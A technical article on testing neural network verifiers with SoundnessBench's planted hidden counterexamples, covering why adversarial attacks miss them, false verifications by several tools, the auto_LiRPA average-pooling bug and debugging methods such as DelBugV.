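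The other difficulty is a mismatch in input ranges, which could ruin the test without anyone noticing. The published code, *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), requires every input coordinate to lie between 0 and 1. The original examples in SoundnessBench lie between −1 and 1, and the boxes around them extend further. With ε = 0.2, about one planted coordinate in ten falls outside the range from −1 to 1, so with 75 input coordinates, practically every planted point has at least one outside it. An attack that clips its inputs to the range of the original data can't reach these points, and a tester would count them as hidden for a reason unrelated to the network. To avoid this, the tester has to map the whole span from −1 − ε to 1 + ε onto the range from 0 to 1 and shrink the radius by the same factor.

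### How many points survive

Of the 260 planted points, 206 (79%) passed. In 22 of the 26 networks, at least seven of the ten points passed. The table gives the number of hidden counterexamples in each network with 25 or 75 inputs.

| Design | ε = 0.2, 25 inputs | ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | ε = 0.5, 25 inputs | ε = 0.5, 75 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN 1 Conv | 9 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| CNN 2 Conv | 7 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
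| CNN 3 Conv | 10 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| CNN AvgPool | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| CNN Tanh | 8 | 10 | – | – |
| CNN Sigmoid | 1 | 10 | – | – |
| ViT | 10 | 10 | – | – |

The MLPs have 10 inputs. Nine points remained for MLP 4 Hidden at each radius, while four remained for MLP 5 Hidden at ε = 0.2 and nine at ε = 0.5.

Four networks account for 34 of the 54 losses: the two with average pooling at ε = 0.2, the smaller sigmoid network, and MLP 5 Hidden at ε = 0.2. The remaining 22 networks kept 91% of their points. Nearly all the losses came at the third check. Only two instances failed the first check, both in the average-pooling network that kept no points, and every planted point passed the second.

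Those two failures suggest that this network's training never fully succeeded, since it had not learned all 20 labels. Average pooling blurs the pattern of ups and downs that distinguishes a planted point from its neighbours, and that pattern is already fainter at the smaller radius. This may explain the poor result, but not why the sigmoid design kept one point with 25 inputs and all ten with 75.

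The number of hidden counterexamples also varies with the random seed. When Zhou and colleagues trained an average-pooling network with five different seeds, the runs produced 9, 10, 9, 9 and 4 hidden counterexamples. A tester who gets a low count should therefore retrain with another seed before giving up on a design.

Another experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion, though its numbers are hard to reconcile with the table. To test whether a verifier's random seed matters, Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on unverifiable instances from two average-pooling networks with ε = 0.2. They report results of 75% and 55.6%, which require at least four and nine instances respectively, but the table lists none for the first network and one for the second. Either these were different networks, or the experiment included planted points that the filter had rejected.

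### Why the attacks miss

Zhou and colleagues measured how far the planted points lie from the decision boundary. The average distance was 0.00073 in the transformer, only about 0.4% of ε, and 0.00026 in the convolutional network, only about 0.05% of ε.

AutoAttack's APGD search can step over the planted point, as the training attack can, because even its smallest step is larger than the average distance to the boundary. A run of 100 iterations contains eight checkpoints, so APGD can halve its step at most eight times, from 2ε to ε/128. The smallest possible step is 0.0016 for the transformer, about twice the average distance, and 0.0039 for the convolutional network, 15 times the distance.

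The distance to the boundary measures only the shortest way out of the misclassified area, which may extend much further in other directions, so a short distance alone doesn't make a counterexample hard to find. In the made-up network with ten inputs, the counterexample at 0.99 is only 0.0008 from a correctly classified input, but in the opposite direction every point up to the corner is a counterexample. PGD misses that area because of the slope over the rest of the box. In the trained networks, the attacks probably fail both because the misclassified areas are small and because of the slope elsewhere in the box, and the two averages don't show how much each contributes.

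### Searching the corners

The method for planting counterexamples is public, so a tool could exploit it. Every planted point lies within 0.02ε of a corner of its box, so a program could look for it by running the network at each corner. Of the 206 hidden counterexamples, 31 are in networks with 10 inputs, where this search is quick. Another 83 are in networks with 25 inputs, where checking all 34 million corners is still manageable on a graphics processor because the networks are small. The remaining 92 are in networks with 75 inputs, which have too many corners to search.

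An attack that searches the right corner may still fail, because the corner itself may be classified correctly. With 25 or more coordinates, at least one is usually close to the full 0.02ε away from the corner. This distance is 0.004 for the transformer and 0.01 for the convolutional network, roughly 5 and 38 times the average distance to the boundary. The classification could therefore become correct again before the corner, although the misclassified area may also be long enough in that direction to include it.

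A more thorough tool would run a short attack with very small steps from every corner. With 10 inputs, this still takes little compute. With 25 inputs and 100 steps per corner, it would take about 3.4 billion gradient computations for one instance, more than training the whole network. A tester who is worried about this can make the counterexamples less predictable by adjusting how close they are to a corner, although nobody has shown that the training works as well with a looser setting.

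### The same idea, used to test attacks

Zimmermann and colleagues planted their adversarial examples to check how researchers evaluate defences. Researchers who propose a defence usually support it by showing that their own attacks on the network fail, but those attacks may fail only because they are weak.

To test whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a defense, Zimmermann and colleagues keep all layers of the defended network except the last. They sample points from the interior and the edge of the box of allowed inputs, and train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every sampled edge point is an adversarial example for the new network. They then run the attack that was originally used to evaluate the defense on this network. If the attack often fails to find an adversarial example even though one exists, it is too weak to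 support the claim of robustness.

Of 13 published defences, 11 had evaluations that failed this test. In one case, the original attack found an adversarial example only 4% of the time because a programming error let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected the error and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded every time on the test, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60% to at most 1%.

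They could make the test harder by moving the decision boundary closer to the planted points. For one defence, this lowered the success rates of two weaker attacks and of random guessing, while FAB still succeeded every time. But they warn that if the test is too hard, even an attack good enough for the original network will fail. They recommend starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds.

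SoundnessBench stays at the hard end of this scale because its filter keeps only the points that a good attack misses. The 206 remaining points don't show that PGD and AutoAttack are poor attacks on ordinary networks, because Zhou and colleagues trained the benchmark's networks against PGD for 5,000 epochs and then selected the points where the attacks failed.

The attacks found no counterexample in any of the 260 regular instances. This is only weak evidence that those instances have none, because the same attacks on the same networks also found nothing in 206 boxes that each contain a counterexample.

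### Hidden from which attacks

A point that passes the filter is hidden from PGD and AutoAttack at those settings, but some of the verifiers found such points. α,β-CROWN, using a search that splits the input region, falsified an average of 65% of the unverifiable instances across the two sigmoid networks. The counts in the table imply that it found a counterexample for the only surviving instance in the smaller network and for three of the ten in the larger one. Splitting probably helps because it gives the search many smaller boxes, and a search confined to a small enough box around x* is likely to find a counterexample.

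Finding the point leaves the ground truth intact, but the instance can then no longer expose a false proof by that tool.

For this reason, Zhou and colleagues treat the benchmark as needing maintenance. When a verifier adopts a new attack, the maintainers should run it on all the planted points. If it finds them, they should train new networks with that attack in place of PGD. The rest of the training can stay the same because the attack is a separate component. Training may become too slow, though, because the new attack has to run on every example in every epoch. An attack that takes minutes per box is practical as a filter but not for 5,000 epochs of training.

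### What the public release gives away

Zhou and colleagues write that the planted points "can be kept away from NN verifier developers", but their public release makes this difficult. The dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has 466 entries, which matches the total of 206 unverifiable and 260 regular instances. In their instructions, they describe the converted download as one folder per network, containing the network, a file for each instance and a list of the files. They do not mention the planted points in that description.

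Leaving out the planted points gives only limited protection. A developer who wants to cheat doesn't need them, because the public evaluation script already shows which instances are unverifiable. A developer who does want the points can use the networks and the recipe to search the corners for them. Anyone who knew the random seed and the settings might also be able to regenerate the points without an attack, because the training program generates the data at random before it trains.

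Disclosure helps a developer looking for bugs, since a known counterexample is the natural place to start tracing a false proof. An organiser who needs secrecy has to keep the seed private along with the points and the labels. The published training program can also run the stronger attacks and write the instance files, so a fresh set needs little new code. The organiser still has to do the training, however, and some runs will yield few usable points.

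## Running the verifiers and reading their answers

With the instances ready, the test itself is simple. The tester runs each verifier on every instance and looks for "verified" on any instance with a planted counterexample. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, an earlier version of the SoundnessBench paper, describe a run with four tools:

- α,β-CROWN, in its 2024 competition version, gets its linear bounds from a library called auto_LiRPA and runs on a graphics processor.
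- NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, organises its search like a logic solver and also gets its bounds from auto_LiRPA.
- PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA List, follows sets of possible values through the layers and can split the input region. It is closed-source, and here it ran only on ordinary processors.
- Marabou, which searches for values that satisfy a list of constraints, also ran on ordinary processors.

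Zhou and colleagues ran seven verifier configurations. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes each, activation splitting, which cuts a neuron's range in two, and input splitting, which cuts the input box along one coordinate. The other three configurations were PyRAT and the 2023 and 2024 versions of Marabou. They included the 2023 version because it accepts the vision transformers, while the 2024 version and PyRAT do not. Five configurations therefore ran on all 26 networks and two ran on 24, for a total of 1,402 runs on unverifiable instances and 1,780 on regular ones.

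Each run had a limit of 100 seconds, so one configuration needs at most 13 hours for all 466 instances. A developer can do that overnight, but it is too long for the annual competition, which caps the combined time limits of a benchmark at six hours (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). Organisers would have to choose 216 of the instances or shorten the limit per run.

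Anyone repeating the comparison should take the two Marabou versions from their competition branches. The 2023 and 2024 competition reports list the same version identifier for both, but the two branches give very different results on these networks. They should also record whether Marabou had access to Gurobi, because Marabou can run without Gurobi and the 2023 fault arose in a step that uses it.

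A scoring script in the repository of Zhou and colleagues reads a tool's results for one network and prints the shares of regular instances that the tool verified and falsified, and the same two shares for unverifiable instances.

### What each answer means

| Answer | On an unverifiable instance | On a regular instance |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Wrong: the verifier has an error | Possibly right, but the true answer is unknown |
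| Falsified | Right if the returned input checks out; the tool found the planted point or another counterexample | Right if the returned input checks out; the network has a counterexample that nobody planted |
| No answer | No evidence about soundness | No evidence about soundness |

A single "verified" answer on an unverifiable instance proves an error, unless the margin at the planted point is so close to zero that rounding could change its sign. This may be why Kaulen and colleagues say only that any "verified" answers on the SoundnessBench instances in the 2025 competition "likely indicate a verifier bug". Those instances use only fully connected layers, convolutions and ReLUs. The set's published description tells entrants that every instance has a counterexample, so it has no decoys.

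Competition scores summarise such errors poorly. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, and scores are then scaled so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100. On the 2023 transformer benchmark that Brix and colleagues describe, Marabou's 200 "verified" answers earned 2,000 points before scaling, compared with 790 for α,β-CROWN. If the organisers had known of one counterexample, Marabou would still have had 1,840 points and received the full 100 for the benchmark. It would have fallen behind α,β-CROWN only if they had refuted at least eight of its answers.

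"No answer" covers timeouts, crashes and an explicit "unknown". It is often the most common result, and not only for specialised tools. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives results for seven general-purpose software verifiers on 912 neural network programs with known answers. With 900 seconds per program, about 85% of the runs were inconclusive and 3% gave a wrong verdict, usually a false alarm. Only PeSCo wrongly declared programs safe, which it did ten times. The paper warns that some correct verdicts might be "lucky guesses", since a tool can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

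### Sixty false verifications

Zhou and colleagues report false verifications as percentages. The table below converts them into counts, using the number of hidden counterexamples that remained in each network after filtering.

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN, activation splitting | α,β-CROWN, input splitting | NeuralSAT, activation splitting | NeuralSAT, input splitting | Marabou 2023 |
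|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN AvgPool, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CNN AvgPool, ε = 0.5, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| CNN Tanh, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| ViT, ε = 0.2, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| ViT, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| The other 21 networks | 166 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 206 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 29 |

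PyRAT and Marabou 2024 made no false verifications, though neither ran on the transformers.

The percentages are easy to misread without the counts. On the average-pooling network with ε = 0.2 and 75 inputs, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both have an error rate of 100%, based on one instance. The lower rate of 66.7% for α,β-CROWN with input splitting at ε = 0.5 comes from six errors. For the average-pooling network with ε = 0.2 and 25 inputs, the published table gives 0% for every tool, but the filter left no hidden counterexamples in that network, so these zeros are not evidence of soundness.

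The 60 false answers concern 39 instances and probably come from only a few bugs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT fail on the same design and both use auto_LiRPA, so Zhou and colleagues think the two tools share a bug in how they handle average pooling. With activation splitting, the tools agreed on all ten instances in the two affected networks. Someone who didn't know about the planted points could have taken this agreement as evidence that the answers were correct.

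Marabou's errors on the transformers also help interpret the 2023 competition, because Zhou and colleagues tested the version that Marabou's team had entered. It verified 19 of the 20 transformer instances with a planted counterexample and all 20 without one, so its "verified" answers were almost no evidence about whether a counterexample existed. The competition's transformers were different networks with much larger inputs, so this result doesn't prove that any particular answer there was false. But it leaves little reason to trust Marabou's answers on the 121 instances that only it verified.

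### Why a bug shows on some instances and not on others

No tool falsely verified any of the ten instances with hidden counterexamples for the average-pooling network with ε = 0.5 and 75 inputs. α,β-CROWN presumably ran the same faulty code on this network as on the two where it failed. Its results on the regular instances suggest why the error did not appear. The table compares this network with three others when activation splitting is used.

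| Network | Regular instances verified | Unverifiable instances verified |
|---|---|---|
| CNN 2 Conv, ε = 0.2, 25 inputs | 10 of 10 | 0 of 7 |
| MLP 4 Hidden, ε = 0.2, 10 inputs | 10 of 10 | 0 of 9 |
| CNN AvgPool, ε = 0.5, 25 inputs | 10 of 10 | 9 of 9 |
| CNN AvgPool, ε = 0.5, 75 inputs | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

On the last network, α,β-CROWN verified no instances of either kind. A wrong bound leads to a false verification only if it becomes positive, and the bounds evidently never became positive within the time limit.

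Suppose the lowest margin in a box is −0.01 and a bug raises every computed lower bound by 1. If the correct bound for the whole box is −6, the faulty bound is −5 and the tool keeps splitting the box. The correct bounds rise as the parts get smaller. Once they are all above −1, the faulty bounds are all positive and the tool returns "verified". If the tool times out first, the bug has no visible effect. A larger radius and more inputs usually make the starting bounds looser, which fits the average-pooling results.

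Size does not explain every case. Marabou 2023 verified all 20 instances of the tanh network with 75 inputs, half of them falsely, but none of the 18 instances of the smaller tanh network. Marabou uses a different method, and the error may depend on how the solver handles each problem.

The number of false verifications also depends on the splitting mode. On the average-pooling network with nine hidden counterexamples, both tools made nine false verifications with activation splitting and fewer with input splitting. One possible reason is that α,β-CROWN can attack the smaller boxes that input splitting creates, and so may find the counterexample before the faulty bounds become positive. Another is that the bounds take longer to become positive with input splitting. A tester should run every mode that users can choose, because a bug may be rare in one and common in another.

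The first two rows of the table are much better evidence of soundness than the last. In those two rows, α,β-CROWN completed proofs for all the regular instances and for none of the instances with a planted counterexample, so its answers depended on whether a counterexample was there. The last row's result of 0 of 10 on both kinds shows only that the tool could not finish.

### Results on the regular instances

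The next table shows how many regular instances each configuration verified. A dagger marks results that Zhou and colleagues consider probably unsound, because the same tool made false verifications on the same design.

| Design | Regular instances | α,β-CROWN, activation | α,β-CROWN, input | NeuralSAT, activation | NeuralSAT, input | PyRAT | Marabou 2023 | Marabou 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
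| CNN 1 Conv | 40 | 18 | 14 | 19 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 18 |
| CNN 2 Conv | 40 | 13 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| CNN 3 Conv | 40 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| CNN AvgPool | 40 | 30† | 28† | 30† | 28† | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CNN Tanh | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10† | 0 |
| CNN Sigmoid | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ViT | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 20† | – |
| MLP 4 Hidden | 20 | 11 | 15 | 11 | 17 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
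| MLP 5 Hidden | 20 | 9 | 13 | 10 | 15 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 260 | 90 | 91 | 93 | 95 | 34 | 41 | 48 |

No tool falsified any regular instance. About 28% of the runs ended in "verified", and the rest ended without an answer. These results don't establish the true answers, since a box without a planted counterexample may contain an accidental one.

The dagger therefore marks a doubtful proof, and the property itself may still hold. Some of the 30 average-pooling instances that α,β-CROWN verified may well be robust, but its "verified" is no evidence of this because it returned the same result on similar boxes with a known counterexample. Results without a dagger are more credible, especially where tools with separate code agree, but the benchmark cannot confirm them individually.

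Leaving out the results marked as doubtful changes the comparison between tools. Marabou 2023 verified 41 regular instances in total and PyRAT verified 34, although PyRAT did not run on the transformers. Without the marked results, Marabou 2023 has 11 and PyRAT still has 34. Ranking the tools by raw totals would therefore have put Marabou 2023 ahead of PyRAT because of Marabou's bugs.

The credible results show some differences in strength. Input splitting worked better than activation splitting on the MLPs, which have only ten inputs. At ε = 0.5, NeuralSAT verified seven of ten regular instances of MLP 4 Hidden with input splitting and one with activation splitting. Activation splitting worked better on the simplest convolutional design, which has 25 or 75 inputs. Marabou improved between its 2023 and 2024 versions, from 3 to 18 verified instances on that design and from 0 to 9 on MLP 4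 Hidden. Zhou and colleagues mention a network on which Marabou verified only 10% of the regular instances, but that was the 2023 version, and the 2024 version verified 60%.

The clean records of PyRAT and Marabou 2024 are also limited evidence that these tools are sound. In the table, neither tool verified any of the 40 regular average-pooling instances or any of the 20 tanh instances, so they may have made no errors on those designs only because they never finished a proof. The results do not show whether Marabou's developers fixed the tanh problem between 2023 and 2024 or whether the new version fails to reach the point where the error would appear.

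For the average pooling, tanh and transformer networks, every configuration that verified anything also falsely verified instances with planted counterexamples. The sigmoid results are limited because the tools verified only one or two regular instances, all in the smaller network, which has just one hidden counterexample.

On at least eight of the 26 networks, no tool verified any instance of either kind. These networks contain 74 of the 206 hidden counterexamples, and the absence of false verifications on those 74 instances is weak evidence that the tested tools are sound. The instances could still reveal unsoundness in a future verifier that is strong enough to reach an answer on them, or in one with a bug large enough to cause a false verification despite loose bounds.

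### When a tool finds the hidden point

Most tools falsified none of the unverifiable instances in most networks. The highest average was α,β-CROWN's 65% on the two sigmoid networks, but that average weights the networks equally even though one has a single hidden counterexample and the other has ten. Across both networks, the tool found four of the 11 counterexamples, or 36%. The other seven instances can still reveal a false verification, but only if the tool finishes within the time limit.

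Chance can also affect the outcome, because attacks start from random points. Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with different random seeds in an appendix, but the percentages they report do not fit the two average-pooling networks they name. For one network, the results range from 55.6% to 66.7%, or five to six out of nine. In the main test, α,β-CROWN with input splitting verified six of nine unverifiable instances on the average-pooling network with ε = 0.5 and 25 inputs, so they probably used that network in the appendix and printed the wrong radius. If so, the number of false verifications varied by one between seeds. The source of the 75% reported for the other network is less clear. A developer who gets a false verification should save the seed and the full output, because the error may not appear on the next run.

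## Tracing a false verification to its cause

A false verification shows that a verifier has a bug but not where the bug is. Every bound that the verifier computes for a region must hold at every input in the region, including the planted counterexample x*. A developer can therefore look for the bug by running the network on x* and checking whether each neuron's value lies within the range that the verifier computed for it.

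### Following the counterexample through the layers

The input values lie within their ranges, because x* is in the box. The margin at x* is zero or below, but the verifier computed a positive lower bound for it, so at some layer a value falls outside its range for the first time. If the tool computes each layer's ranges from those of the layer before, the code that computed this layer's ranges is wrong, because it started from ranges that contained the true values and produced one that did not.

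If the tool split the region, the developer has to look at the part that contains x*. To find it, the developer follows the splits from the beginning, taking the side that x* is on each time. For example, if a split divides a neuron's range at zero and the neuron's value at x* is 0.3, the developer follows the positive half. The path should end at a part that the tool closed with a positive bound, and the ranges for that part are the ones to compare. If the path stops early because no part contains x*, the splitting code dropped a piece of the region, and the bounds may be correct.

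Tools that work backwards from the output, such as α,β-CROWN, allow a more precise test. Each time they replace a layer with straight-line bounds, they get a linear function of the values in an earlier layer. The developer can evaluate each function at the values x* produces in that layer. Each function should be a lower bound on the one before, so the result should never rise. In a false verification it must rise somewhere, because it starts at zero or below and ends above zero. The replacement where it rises is wrong, either because of a bug in its own code or because it used a wrong range for some neuron. The developer can test that range in the same way.

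### The average-pooling bug

Zhou and colleagues traced the errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT on average-pooling networks to auto_LiRPA, the library both tools use to compute bounds. Average pooling has two settings, the width of the window whose values it averages and the step by which the window moves. auto_LiRPA treated the two as equal, so it returned wrong bounds without a warning for the SoundnessBench networks, where they differed.

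A window of width 3 slides over the five inputs 0, 0, 0, 6, 6. With a step of 1, it has three positions, with means 0, 2 and 4. With a step of 3, it has only one position, with mean 0. Bounds computed for a step of 3 may be free of errors, but they apply to a different network from the one with a step of 1.

A made-up instance shows how this leads to a false verification. Let the original example be (0, 0, 0, 5, 5) with ε = 1, and let the margin be 5.5 minus the sum of the pooled values. Call the inputs a, b, c, d and e. The correct margin and the one that results from the wrong step are

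step 1: h = 5.5 − (a + 2b + 3c + 2d + e)/3

step 3: h = 5.5 − (a + b + c)/3

The correct margin is 0.5 at the original example and −0.5 at (0, 0, 0, 6, 6), so the second point is a counterexample. The faulty formula ignores the last two inputs. Since a, b and c lie between −1 and 1, the formula's lowest value in the box is 4.5, so the tool returns "verified".

The backward test finds the error immediately. The value at the counterexample is 5.5 − (0 + 2 + 4) = −0.5 before the tool replaces the pooling layer and 5.5 afterwards. Pooling is linear and needs no approximation, so the replacement should not have changed the value.

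The assumption is easy to make because PyTorch, which many researchers use to build their networks, sets the step equal to the width by default. A developer who tested the library on networks with the default setting would have found correct bounds every time. A test suite therefore has to vary the settings of each operation as well as the operations themselves.

Zhou and colleagues gave their test cases to the developers of auto_LiRPA, who corrected the library, and both verifiers have adopted the correction. A library can avoid this kind of error by rejecting any network that uses a setting it does not yet support, so that the verifier gives no answer instead of a misleading one.

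### Tools that share a library

The shared library explains why α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave the same ten false verifications. Comparing their results can still expose errors in what they do not share, such as the order in which they split neurons. Anyone who compares verifiers should first find out which libraries and solvers each one uses.

A verifier without the bug could have contradicted α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Zhou and colleagues report that Marabou falsified 25% of the unverifiable average-pooling instances, averaged over the four networks. Given the number of instances in each network, this is possible only if Marabou found counterexamples to every instance in one network and to none in the others. That network is most likely the one with a single unverifiable instance, which α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had both reported as verified. If so, an ordinary comparison with Marabou would have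 revealed the bug on that instance, although a developer would have had to notice one contradiction among hundreds of results.

### Marabou's unexplained errors

The final version of the SoundnessBench paper, from December 2025, gives no confirmed explanation for Marabou's own false verifications on the tanh and transformer networks. Marabou's developers suspected Marabou's connection to Gurobi's quadratic programming engine, which handles conditions containing products of variables. This fits the transformers, since attention multiplies computed quantities, and it fits the 2023 competition, where Gurobi returned "infeasible" on problems that should have had solutions. It is less obvious why the engine would matter for a tanh network, which multiplies no computed quantities.

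A hidden counterexample x* could narrow down the cause. The developer can run the network on x*, insert the resulting values into the conditions that Marabou passes to Gurobi, and check each one. If any condition fails by more than rounding error, Marabou has encoded the problem incorrectly, for example by including a bound that excludes x*. If all of them hold, the problem has a solution, so "infeasible" is the wrong result, and the fault is in Gurobi or in how Marabou called it or interpreted its output.

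Later competition results do not help because Marabou is not among the 13 tools listed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

### Shrinking the failing network

Even the smaller SoundnessBench networks have over a thousand neurons, so a developer who traces x* through one has many values to check. Delta debugging, a general technique for software that fails on a large input, reduces this work. A program repeatedly simplifies the input, keeping each change after which the software still fails. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) applies this technique to neural network verifiers.

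The tool takes a failing instance, the faulty verifier and a second verifier, called the oracle, that gives the right answer. In each round it simplifies the network and runs both verifiers on the result. It keeps the change if the two still contradict each other, or if the faulty verifier returns an invalid counterexample. If either verifier times out or crashes, there is nothing to compare, so the tool undoes the change and tries another. The input region and the property stay the same throughout.

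The changes have to leave the network's behaviour at the counterexample intact, and DelBugV has three ways of doing this:

- It fixes every ReLU in a layer to its state at the counterexample. A ReLU that receives a positive number there becomes a plain copy of its input, and one that receives a negative number becomes zero. The layer is then linear, and the tool can multiply it into the next one.
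- It rewrites a convolution as an ordinary layer and then does the same.
- It merges two neurons in a layer into one, or deletes a neuron that outputs zero at the counterexample.

In a small example network from Elsaleh and Katz, two neurons have the values 4 and 2 for one input, and their connections to the output have weights 0.25 and 2. Together they contribute 0.25 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 5. DelBugV merges them into one neuron with the average value, 3, and gives it a weight of 5/3, so it also contributes 5. The new network may behave differently for other inputs.

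Elsaleh and Katz tested DelBugV on 13 disagreements from the 2021 competition, which involved Marabou and three other verifiers.

| Original network | Cases | Neurons before | Neurons after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 11 | 310 | 6 to 13 |
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 1,306 | 11 |
| Convolutional image classifier | 1 | 9,326 | 12 |

DelBugV achieved a reported average reduction of 96.8%, about two thirds of which came from fixing ReLUs. In six cases, only an input and an output layer remained. Such a network has no ReLUs, so if a verifier still gives a wrong answer on it, the developer can rule out the code that bounds or splits them. The neuron counts are hard to interpret, though. The digit network takes 784 pixels as input, so a version with 11 neurons can't have a separate neuron for each pixel. Either DelBugV also merged inputs, or the count after shrinking leaves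 some of them out.

The order of the changes affected the running time more than the result. When DelBugV tried to merge pairs of neurons in an arbitrary order, 37% of the attempts succeeded. When it started with neurons inactive at the counterexample and paired those with similar values, 76% did. Both orders shrank the networks by 96%. Each failed attempt requires at least one run of a verifier, so the second order saves a lot of time.

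Relying on an oracle risks what Elsaleh and Katz call a "flip", in which a change to the network makes the faulty verifier answer correctly and the oracle answer incorrectly. Their answers still differ, so DelBugV continues, but the network it is shrinking now exposes a bug in the oracle. Elsaleh and Katz consider a flip unlikely because each change is small, and they suggest using several oracles that must agree. DelBugV can run without an oracle only if the faulty verifier returns invalid counterexamples, so running it that way does not help with a false "verified".

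A planted counterexample would remove the need for an oracle. All three kinds of change preserve the output at the chosen point, apart from rounding, so x* should remain a counterexample after each one. The developer can confirm this by running the smaller network on x* once. If it does, "verified" is still the wrong answer, whatever other tools return, and a flip cannot happen. This matters for the average-pooling bug, where α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT could not have served as each other's oracle. DelBugV also needs a failing instance to start from, as Zhou and colleagues point out, and SoundnessBench can supply one.

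If a verifier has two bugs, shrinking the network can still remove the conditions for one and leave a small network that triggers only the other, so a developer should rerun the original instance after fixing the code. DelBugV's methods also work only on piecewise-linear functions, such as the ReLU. They do not cover tanh or the softmax in a transformer's attention, so tracing Marabou's unexplained errors would require new ways to simplify a network.

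### Comparing bounds with ordinary runs

A developer can also look for wrong bounds without a known counterexample. In the pooling example, the faulty bound puts the margin at 4.5 or more throughout the box, but the margin at the original example is 0.5. Running the network on the original example refutes the bound, even though the network classifies that example correctly.

Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui of the University of New South Wales presented a method based on this comparison at AIware, a conference on AI-powered software, in July 2026. Their paper is called *Detecting Unsoundness in Neural Network Verifiers via Concrete–Abstract Consistency*. A concrete run computes exact values, up to rounding, for a single input, while an abstract run computes bounds for the whole region. Sui's group builds a verifier called ACT. According to its entry in the report by Ladner and colleagues, ACT uses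 the method to compare sampled concrete runs with its own abstract bounds. A sampled value outside its bounds reveals an error.

This kind of check works on any network, including one for which the property is true. In the toy network from the beginning, a bug that made every ReLU's upper limit too small by 1 did not show in the answer for the true property z > −5. But one of the two ReLUs exceeds its faulty limit of 3 on a sixteenth of the box, so a hundred random inputs have a 99.8% chance of including at least one point that reveals the bug.

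Comparing the verifier's bounds with sampled values can expose an error even if the verifier never finishes a proof. On the average-pooling network where the faulty bounds never became positive, this comparison could have revealed the error after a single pass. It also identifies the layer and neuron with the wrong bound, so the developer doesn't have to search through the splits.

Random samples rarely reach extreme values, however. Suppose a neuron adds 75 inputs, each between −1 and 1. Its largest possible value is 75, but random inputs mostly cancel out, so the sum is typically within 5 of zero. If a bug lowered the upper bound from 75 to 30, a random input would expose it less than once in a billion tries. Using gradients to find inputs that push the neuron as high or as low as possible would expose this error in a few steps. In deeper layers, the gradient search can fail for the same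 reasons that attacks on the margin do.

The comparison also covers only the bounds. A verifier can compute every range correctly and still return a false "verified" because it lost part of the region while splitting, because a solver wrongly returned "infeasible", or because it misread the property. Troxell and colleagues used instances of known robustness to find an error of the last kind, in the handling of "or" conditions. A planted counterexample can catch all of these, since it tests the final answer. It also works on closed-source tools such as PyRAT, whose internal bounds outsiders may not be able to see.

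The comparison can also miss errors in reading the network file. ACT converts each network into an internal form before analysing it. If the concrete runs also used the converted network, a conversion mistake would affect both sides equally, and the comparison would not reveal it. It would have missed auto_LiRPA's wrong pooling step if the error had entered this way. The concrete runs should therefore use the original file and separate software, as the competition's organisers do when they check counterexamples with ONNX Runtime.

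### Checking the rules instead of the runs

A symbolic check of a bounding rule covers all values at once, including rare ones that sampling can miss. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) introduces a language for writing the rules verifiers use to bound each operation, along with a program that checks them. To test the program, its developers inserted random errors into the rules of existing verifiers, such as a minus for a plus, a minimum for a maximum or an upper bound for a lower one. The program detected unsoundness for every operation they tried, usually in less than a second for the simple ones. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes a related system, ProveSound. When a check fails, ProveSound gives the developer values that define a concrete network on which the rule is wrong, and that network can then serve as a test case.

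These systems check the written form of a rule, while the verifier runs separate code. The average-pooling bug might well have passed such a check, because the rule for bounding a mean is simple and auto_LiRPA's error was in which inputs it assigned to each mean.

*Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) combines a proof with tests of the running program for VERAPAK, a framework that divides an input region into parts and passes them to other tools. It therefore addresses the splitting errors that a comparison of bounds would miss. The proof assumes exact real numbers, but the Python program rounds its results, so a fuzzer compares the program's behaviour with the specification. During development, a mismatch can reveal a mistake in either the program or the specification. After the proof is complete, a mismatch indicates a mistake in the program.

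### A second perfect score on the transformers

The 2026 competition shows why a verifier with an internal check still needs its answers tested. It again included the vision transformer benchmark on which Marabou had verified all 200 instances in 2023. ACT verified all 200, while α,β-CROWN verified 123 and Vibecheck, a new tool from Stony Brook University, verified 111. No tool falsified any instance.

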